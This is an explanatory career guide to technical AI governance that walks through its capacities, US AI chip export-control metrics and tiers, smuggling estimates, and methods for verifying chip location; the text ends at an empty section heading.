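# Careers in technical AI governance: the work between engineering and policy

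## What technical AI governance work is

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, where "technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. AI governance covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. People do technical governance work in government testing institutes, regulators, standards committees, think tanks, universities and AI companies. One might measure how capable a new model is, while another works out whether an inspector could confirm what a data centre has been computing.

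Technical AI governance work can show where governments need to act. For example, someone who follows progress in video generation can forecast how convincing deepfakes will become and warn ministers early. The work can also help governments choose between policies, such as making developers register their models or making them disclose information about them, when the better option may depend on technical details. It can also add options. For example, a reliable way to test a model from outside the company makes independent audits more practical.

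### Models, compute and tests

An AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Developers write code that uses the weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. They set the weights through training, in which computers process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model. Anyone who obtains the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's consent, so governments worry about the theft of weights as well as what developers do with them.

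Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure the amount of work, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so it needs a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. Compute attracts rule-makers because, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, it depends on physical hardware. A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, and the United States restricts exports of the most capable ones.

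An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Usually a tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores the answers. In red-teaming, the tester deliberately looks for ways to make the model misbehave. Testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 text fragments, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs only 20 fragments long, against an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. If a model writes working malicious code during a test, the tester knows it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may have phrased the request badly. Tests of behaviour therefore set only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and they cannot assure an official that the model is safe.

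Verification means checking that a party keeps a rule, or that a specific claim holds, without relying on that party's word. Confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it trained a model on one particular dataset is verification, whereas finding out what data went into the model is assessment. A stated claim can be hard to check because the developer may have a reason to cheat and often has secrets to protect. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues discuss a protocol that Choi and co-workers proposed for this problem in 2023. The developer has to give the checker its data, weights and code, and the check can still miss a small amount of harmful data slipped into the training set.

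### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues sort the field's open problems into a grid of four targets and six capacities. The targets are the things governance can act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI systems in the world). The capacities are the abilities people need to understand and steer AI. The researchers do not claim that the six are exhaustive or free of overlap. The jobs below each illustrate one capacity.

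| Capacity | What it provides | An example of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Knowledge of what an AI system can do and how it affects society | A researcher at a government institute writes tests of a model's hacking ability, runs them and reports the results |
| Access | A way for outsiders to study systems and data without unacceptable cost to privacy | An engineer builds a protected computing environment in which an auditor can test a model but cannot copy its weights |
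| Verification | Grounds for accepting or rejecting a specific claim | A hardware security specialist designs a check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is |
| Security | Protection against theft, tampering and unauthorised use | A security engineer looks for routes by which an intruder could steal a model's weights, and closes them |
| Operationalisation | Concrete procedures and requirements that carry out a legal or ethical aim | A technical officer at a regulator specifies which test results developers must report, and in what form |
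| Ecosystem monitoring | A current picture of how AI is developing and spreading | An analyst estimates the training compute of each major new model and publishes the trend |

The same capacity calls for different skills depending on the target. Verifying data means confirming what a developer used for training, while verifying compute may mean establishing where a chip is or what it has calculated. A developer whose model a rival has stolen may want to prove that it spent the compute to train that model, and a customer may want proof that the chatbot they are using is the version an auditor examined. However, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues treat operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring each as one field across all four targets.

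The paper's guide for readers matches cryptographers and hardware engineers to problems in assessment, access, verification and security. It matches statisticians to assessment and ecosystem monitoring, and people in applied machine learning to every capacity except verification.

Some of these capacities conflict. An auditor who can study a model's internals learns more than one who sees only its answers, but deeper access may also help someone steal the model. Researchers have already recovered one undisclosed dimension of commercial models' design from the raw scores that the models assign to possible next words, though it is unclear how much this threatens developers in practice. Similarly, a government could take a chip-monitoring tool meant to spot very large training runs and use it against people who use the hardware for legitimate purposes. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues call many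 of the tools they list hypothetical, do not claim that all are feasible, and warn against treating political disputes as engineering problems.

### From a policy aim to a measurement

The jobs differ in subject but tend to follow the same steps. Someone in authority states an aim in ordinary or legal language. A technically trained person chooses a measurable proxy for it, tests how well the measurement works, and explains the result and its margin of error to the decision-makers. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) describe the work from the government's side as informing priorities, putting policies into practice and enforcing compliance.

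Labelling AI-generated content illustrates these steps. Policymakers want people to be able to tell synthetic media from authentic media, and Article 50 of the AI Act includes requirements for this. A common technical answer is the watermark, a signal that people cannot perceive but a detector program can. Before anyone tests watermarks, somebody has to define what counts as AI-generated, because a genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool fits neither category. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues report that watermarks hold up better in images and sound than in text, and that forgers may be able to imitate them. Some schemes instead attach a signed record of origin to the file, but anyone can remove it. Reuel and colleagues judged that the tools of the time could not meet the requirements of Article 50. For a legislature to use that finding, an adviser has to explain which media it covers,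 how determined a forger the test assumed, and how often the detector raises a false alarm.

The result may end up in a law, a regulator's guidance or a standard, which differ in force. A law is binding, and courts and regulators enforce it. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law or what it expects. It usually isn't binding by itself, but firms follow it because the same regulator will judge them. A standard is a technical document that specifies a procedure or a property, and a committee of experts in a standards body agrees on it. Firms may ignore it until a law or a contract refers to it. For example, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and leaves others to write the protocols. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President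 Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, tied the reporting of red-team results to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Much of what a law achieves therefore depends on documents that few legislators read. Reuel, Soder and colleagues point out that standards bodies draw mostly on experts from the industry concerned, so companies may end up shaping their own obligations. They also cite the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, and it escaped closer scrutiny because it was mistakenly classified as low-risk. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

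Their paper's main aim was to find where policy required more than existing tools could do. They examined five documents: the AI Act, the US executive order, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. For each requirement, they asked whether current methods could meet it. The AI Act requires attention to bias in the datasets behind high-risk systems, but researchers have no agreed way to turn fairness into a technical specification. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, yet no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. Governments in all three jurisdictions wanted risks evaluated, though no evaluations existed for many of them. Chinese rules require recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", but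 techniques for holding a model to chosen values worked only some of the time, and users could get round them.

The paper's sample of five documents is small, and it omits China's rules on generative AI for lack of space. Its assessment of the tools also dates from mid-2024, but its conclusion that there are two jobs to fill has held up better. Some people have to build the missing tools, and others have to work in public institutions and know which tools are missing before a rule depends on them.

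### Compliance work and safety research

Employers also use "AI governance" to mean making sure that an organisation's own use of AI complies with the law and its internal policies. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, defines the term as the laws, policies, frameworks and organisational practices that guide AI toward responsible and compliant use. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 1,143 US privacy vacancies from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025 and found that more than half mentioned AI. The most common titles were Privacy Counsel, with 59 advertisements, and Privacy Analyst, with 48; only 28 were for a Privacy Engineer. They conclude that employers often add AI governance duties to existing privacy posts. However, they identified mentions of AI by matching phrases such as "machine learning", so a post that mentions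 AI may not include AI governance duties. They also sampled only privacy vacancies, so their data cannot show how other departments divide the work.

Technical governance specialists work out what a rule should measure and whether an outsider could tell if a firm broke it, while compliance officers mostly take the rules as given and check whether the firm meets them. The two jobs overlap at companies that train frontier models, where one evaluation can satisfy a legal duty and also improve the method of testing. Job seekers will learn more from a vacancy's list of daily tasks than from its job title.

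Technical governance and safety research may use identical methods, but they differ in purpose. Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave better, while technical governance researchers try to help people make and enforce decisions about those systems. For example, a safety researcher faced with adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) trains the model to resist them. For governance, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues emphasize detecting attacks as they happen, partly because a record of how often they occur helps people judge the threat and decide when to correct a deployment. They concede that security is close to the boundary between the two fields. Others place that boundary differently, and Soder and Wei, in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, count "safeguards" as part of technical governance.

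### How the field formed

Researchers were doing much of this work before it had a common name. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an essay for people worried about large-scale risks from AI, was an early attempt to present it as a career. According to the essay, these readers tended to see only two options, technical work on aligning AI and non-technical work on policy. It added a third, technical work that mainly improves the chances that governance succeeds, such as chip engineering, information security, forecasting and standards. As a comparison, it pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on a broad range of equipment to check that countries comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. One expert estimated at the time that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time staff did such work with a focus on large-scale risks, not counting the many people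 who did similar work for other reasons. A later update added model evaluations, which the original had underplayed.

The position paper by Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Undheim followed in June 2024 and ended with a promise of a research agenda. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, with 33 authors, supplied the taxonomy that others now use. Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) then held the one-day *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Its programme ranged from hardware security to audits and compute measurement.

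A second workshop took place at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026. Soder and Wei proposed it, arguing that the field still lacked "a consistent, dedicated venue" for its research. Neu and Paquette report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals. The workshop's acceptance is evidence of interest among machine learning researchers, though not of jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with its own technical governance team, had six papers at the workshop, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes. One of them, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how governments could check compliance if they agreed to restrict research on frontier AI.

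Work on the six capacities has grown unevenly, at least in foreign policy, the one domain where someone has counted it. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, a paper for the Seoul workshop, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records, most of them by title and abstract, for research that evaluates AI in foreign-policy tasks. They found 12 papers, overwhelmingly about assessment, with far less on access, verification, security or operationalisation.

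## Setting and enforcing limits on AI chips

The United States uses export controls to limit which countries can buy its most capable AI chips. Sellers need a government licence before sending listed goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. It introduced its main AI chip controls in October 2022, explaining in the Federal Register (2022) that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, for example to make military decisions faster and more accurate. The controls cover the data-centre chips that train AI models, not the simpler chips inside weapons. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a compute governance researcher, compares the chips in tanks and rockets to the one in a washing machine.

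In rough order, someone chooses which property of a chip to measure, sets a limit on it, predicts how chip companies will redesign their products to stay under the limit, and drafts the rule. Officials then review licence applications, while investigators and outside analysts look for chips that reached forbidden buyers anyway. Their findings inform the next version of the rule.

### Choosing a measure

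Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so a cluster's speed depends on the links between chips as well as on the chips themselves. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its processing performance reached a set level and its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second.

The restrictions covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, needed to bring its chips under only one of them. It made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which were versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower links. The first of these was on sale within months, according to *Technical governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact work.

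BIS replaced the measure a year later. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. The new rule dropped link speed, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter Nvidia had designed its China chips around. It introduced two quantities in its place:

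- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula counts it as two operations because data sheets do. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Chips usually work faster on smaller numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this out. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a company cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made with older technology.

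The 2023 rule set two tiers for data-centre chips. A chip is in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The table applies the formulas to the H100 and to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule. It uses commonly reported figures for the H20's speed and die area.

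| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result under the 2023 rule | Top tier | Below both tiers |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The rule counts only dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut, so an official who copied the data sheet's figure would get a TPP twice as high as the correct one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which covers a later rule, supports the lower value. It cites an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

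### Predicting the redesign

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If a company split the H100 design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would stay at 19.4 and the rule would still restrict it. The company would have to split the design into ten pieces to bring each one's TPP below 1,600, and connecting ten times as many chips is more expensive, uses more power and reduces speed.

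The same kind of calculation predicts the H20's performance. On a die of 814 mm², any chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more has a density of at least 2.9, which puts it in the lower tier. The fastest unrestricted chip on that die therefore has a TPP just under 2,400, and the H20 is within 2% of that limit. Anyone who knew the rule and the size of Nvidia's die could have worked this out before the H20 existed. A technically trained rule-writer can repeat the calculation for each draft and consider whether the fastest permitted chip is acceptable.

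A limit on calculating speed also leaves out the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which often matters more for running a trained model. The H20's memory was at least as fast as the H100's. In December 2024, BIS moved to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The US government blocked sales of the H20 in 2025.

Another gap in the 2023 rule is its exemption for chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, unless the chips' TPP is 4,800 or more. The exemption covers most gaming chips, but buyers can still physically install them in data centres. Rule-writers therefore have to judge how useful gaming chips would be there, which depends on their memory, links and cooling.

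### Writing rules and reviewing licences

BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. Some commenters pointed out that the rule's performance measure could be calculated in several ways. BIS agreed and replaced it with TPP, which it defined in more detail. One commenter argued that only a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations anyway. It also worked with its Technical Advisory Committees, through which industry experts advise the agency, to revise the limits.

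Issuing rules quickly leaves less time to check them for mistakes. Commenters wanted consultation before rules took effect and more time to comply. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It therefore often issues interim final rules, which take effect before the public is asked to comment. This makes the engineers who see a draft beforehand more important for catching loopholes than they would be in a slower process.

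Once a rule is in force, licensing officers apply it to individual sales. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for Macau. It generally presumed approval elsewhere, unless the buyer's parent company was headquartered in one of those places. BIS had read credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The officer therefore has to classify the chip and find out who owns the customer.

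The rule created a quicker route for lower-tier chips. The seller notifies BIS before exporting to China, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to respond. BIS asks the seller for the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet or other document showing how the company markets it. A reviewer with a background in chip design can check whether the claimed speed is plausible for a die of that size, and whether a chip sold as a consumer product has features that only a data centre would need.

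### Estimating how many chips get through

Analysts estimate chip smuggling by combining incomplete sources. They usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents so that totals are comparable. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This method ignores differences in memory, software and the links between chips.

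Early work found only limited smuggling. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the routes smugglers could use and warned that quantities could grow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) then searched three online marketplaces for chips offered by sellers in China and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. From this, CNAS researchers inferred a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. They called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same chips or invent stock to attract buyers, and large deals may never appear online.

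The most recent broad estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, it estimated the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators discover.

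Trade records provide a partial check. Countries on both sides of a border record the goods that cross it, and the two records should roughly match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its analyses, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled. But countries can disagree about the origin or value of a legal shipment, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. If each chip cost $40,000 as part of a finished server, which is a guess, the gap would represent about 80,000 chips, or roughly an eighth of Epoch's median estimate. Such records can support the claim that smuggling through one country is large, but they can't establish the total amount smuggled.

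These estimates can influence policy. BIS attributed the concerns behind its 2023 revision to open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence. An analyst outside government can therefore affect a rule without seeing classified information, as long as officials can check the method. Engineers are also developing ways for chips to confirm their own location, a capability that several bills in Congress would require.

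### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip export licensing. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government has since relaxed limits on direct chip sales to China while making it harder for China to get chips through other countries.

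In January 2026, BIS opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is newer than the H100, with the same calculating speed and more memory. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 50% cap on the quantity and a 25% charge whose legal basis is debatable. It cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow 900,000 H200-equivalents. The H200 is still a restricted chip, since its TPP is over three times the top-tier limit, but the government changed how it treats applications to sell restricted chips.

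Chinese companies can also rent chips without importing them. A cloud provider in Malaysia, for example, can let a customer in Beijing use its data centre over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, according to 80,000 Hours. A House vote alone does not change the law, and the restriction now in force is a rule from the executive branch. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

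Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. The limit equals about 758 H100s. At their theoretical top speed, they would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's compute threshold. Real training runs would take much longer because they achieve only part of that speed. The limit is therefore too low for competitive frontier training runs, though it allows small ones.

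The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as one. A Chinese company could therefore get around it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The chips could not exchange results fast enough to train one large model well, but they would be much better suited to running finished models or many small experiments, which divide easily. Whether this workaround matters depends on how much of the compute that worries officials goes to each use. BIS can reconsider that technical question after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

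Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS's rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts buyers with a US parent company. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with this much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

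### BIS and its technical capacity

80,000 Hours lists BIS among the main US government employers for technical governance. The agency needs people who can define and check chip metrics, assess customers and trace shipments, and the November rule adds work in all three areas. A reviewer may now have to determine how much computing power a foreign data centre provides to each of its customers.

There are signs that BIS lacks the capacity for this. The forum post on the H200 argues that limited resources and a lack of jurisdiction in China may prevent BIS from enforcing the conditions on those sales. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that BIS did not seem ready to advise the public on it, though BIS replied that it had trained its staff and held a public briefing on the day of publication. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, November 2026)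 reported that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled a diversion investigation involving Nvidia. This evidence doesn't show how many engineers BIS employs or how skilled they are, and officials can fail to act on a case for reasons other than a lack of expertise.

BIS also does not always control its own rules. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the November rule and directed the work. Someone who joins BIS to design chip rules may find that others make the main choices. Engineers who want to influence them may do better in an advisory post elsewhere in the executive branch, although such posts can disappear when the administration changes.

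### Jobs outside government and the backgrounds they need

Most technical work on chip policy outside government is research. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a review of careers for hardware experts, names CNAS, CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and RAND as employers in Washington. Researchers there interview specialists, write short briefings for officials and study possible rules. Others forecast how quickly chips will improve, or map the supply chain to find the steps that only a few companies can perform.

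Chip and cloud companies need similar skills to follow the rules. A cloud provider with several sites has to work out whether they count as linked, which depends on how its engineers route data and share workloads. Suppliers have to keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. When a company manufactures or packages advanced chips for other firms, the rules presume that some of those chips fall in the top tier. Lawyers lead much of this compliance work, but they need engineers to establish the facts.

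The 80,000 Hours review recommends knowledge of chip architecture and design, hardware security, cryptography, semiconductor manufacturing, cloud computing and distributed computing, among other fields. Different tasks need different skills. Someone who has designed processors can predict the best chip that a draft rule would permit. Someone who has worked in a chip factory can judge whether a Chinese manufacturer could produce a substitute in large numbers, and a data-centre engineer can say what a customer could do with 750 rented chips. Estimating smuggling also requires people who can work with customs records and company registries, ideally in Chinese, and who know enough statistics to give a range that reflects the uncertainty.

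The review argues that the most useful expertise takes years of study or work. It advises experienced hardware engineers to apply for policy fellowships or research posts, and says some can move directly into senior roles. It suggests that recent graduates first work in industry, preferably on AI chips at a company such as Nvidia. People who have not yet specialised usually need a degree in computer engineering, and the review doubts that everyone interested in AI governance should take this route.

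The review roughly estimated that, as of mid-2023, 3 to 12 full-time equivalents were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. The author got these figures by asking around, and they cover only people whose main concern was existential risk. At that time, 80,000 Hours was unsure whether governments would hire hardware experts directly. In its newer guide to technical governance, it expects many new regulatory roles focused on hardware within a few years, but gives no number.

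### Do the controls work?

The value of these jobs depends partly on whether chip controls work, and the best evidence that they do concerns manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that US restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce AI chips at the scale that frontier models require. It also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Chip smuggling supports this view, because buyers would have less reason to smuggle if domestic chips were as good.

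However, the same smuggling means that many chips get past the controls. If Epoch's median estimate is right, China obtained half as many H100-equivalents through smuggling as it did through legal purchases and domestic production combined. Critics also argue that restrictions push customers toward foreign competitors. A member of Congress passed on this concern to BIS in 2022, warning that products made in China and elsewhere would fill the gap. China may be building its chip industry faster because of the controls, but nobody can observe what it would have done without them, so the size of this effect is a matter of judgement.

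Even effective controls may work only for a time, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability as training methods improve. Heim's interview covers the possibility that within a decade or two a home computer could do what now takes an AI supercomputer. He responds that the largest developers would still have better models, and that limits on compute can allow time to prepare defences. This argument favours work that has an effect soon over long training for a policy that may stop working.

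80,000 Hours warns that restricting access to compute could also increase international tension or concentrate power, and that better knowledge of AI hardware could lead to cheaper chips and faster AI development. Whether someone should take one of these jobs therefore depends on their views about competition between the United States and China as well as their technical skills.

More engineers can help when controls fail because of a badly chosen metric, as in 2022, or because too few people are investigating smuggling, but they can do much less when leaders decide to sell the chips. The 900,000 H200s that the cap would permit exceed Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China through 2025, and no improvement to the TPP formula would prevent those sales.

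## Verifying where AI chips are and what they compute

An export licence names the buyer and the country a chip may go to, but BIS has little way of knowing where the chip is a year later. Reuel and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Verification researchers look for ways to locate chips, and they also work on the harder problem of how an inspector could tell what a chip has been calculating. Export officials already need to know where chips are. Governments that agreed to limit the training of frontier models would also need to know what the chips were doing.

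### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation works badly for this purpose. Data centres tend to block the signals, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals measure signal delay instead. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds:

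maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

A reply after 10 ms therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, and one that answers in 10 ms cannot be in Guangzhou. Each landmark's reply time gives a circle that contains the chip, so with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

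Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Detours and congestion slow a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is nearby, but a slow one only gives officials a reason to investigate.

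An owner with private links can also get a signal through faster than ordinary internet traffic. A cautious verifier can assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. The 10 ms reply then allows a distance of 1,500 km, still too short to reach Guangzhou. But from informal experiments with real delays, IAPS researchers expected honest owners to fail this stricter test often, perhaps in more than half of cases. More landmarks would help, especially near borders. Qingdao in China is only about 600 km from Seoul, so a Seoul landmark needs a reply in under 6 ms to rule out Qingdao, or under 4 ms on the stricter assumption.

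The delay shows that something nearby replied, but not that it was the chip. So the landmark's message contains a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could have a cheap computer in Singapore reply for a chip in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and colleagues, notes that location checks need little from the chip beyond reliable proof of its identity, and that better physical protection of the key would make the checks much more trustworthy.

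The method also requires that nobody with a motive to cheat controls the landmarks and that somebody keeps a registry of where each chip belongs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the chip must be running and connected to a network, so the method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches the figures in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which reports 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The 2024 paper had estimated that a simple system would cost less than $1 million over several years, so a first estimate in this field can be far too low.

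Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips, and Nvidia sells its customers a related product, Fleet Intelligence. The software runs on a data centre's servers and sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. On the two newest chip generations it also obtains signed proof of identity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

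Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outsider has checked this figure and that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered models. Until now customers have chosen whether to install the tool, so the figure is poor evidence that the software covers chips whose owners have something to hide. The article also cites a CSET estimate that delay checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and they reveal nothing about a customer who rents the chips from abroad.

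### Inspections and returned chips

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared methods of locating chips in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They concluded that delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach. They also warned that the significant shortcomings of location checks had received too little attention.

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that could be in place within about a year, some for locating chips and some for checking customers and how they use chips. They rated only on-site inspection as both established and highly effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for equipment that had already left, and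 one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. Where they have time, inspectors can also request a cryptographic signature from a running chip, which is harder to fake than a label.

Another proposal would have officials choose chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. If a tenth of a buyer's chips have gone to China and officials request 30, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The burden on data centres would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at one American centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. But nobody has tried the method for export controls,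 and BIS would first need a registry of chips and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

### Chips that need permission to run

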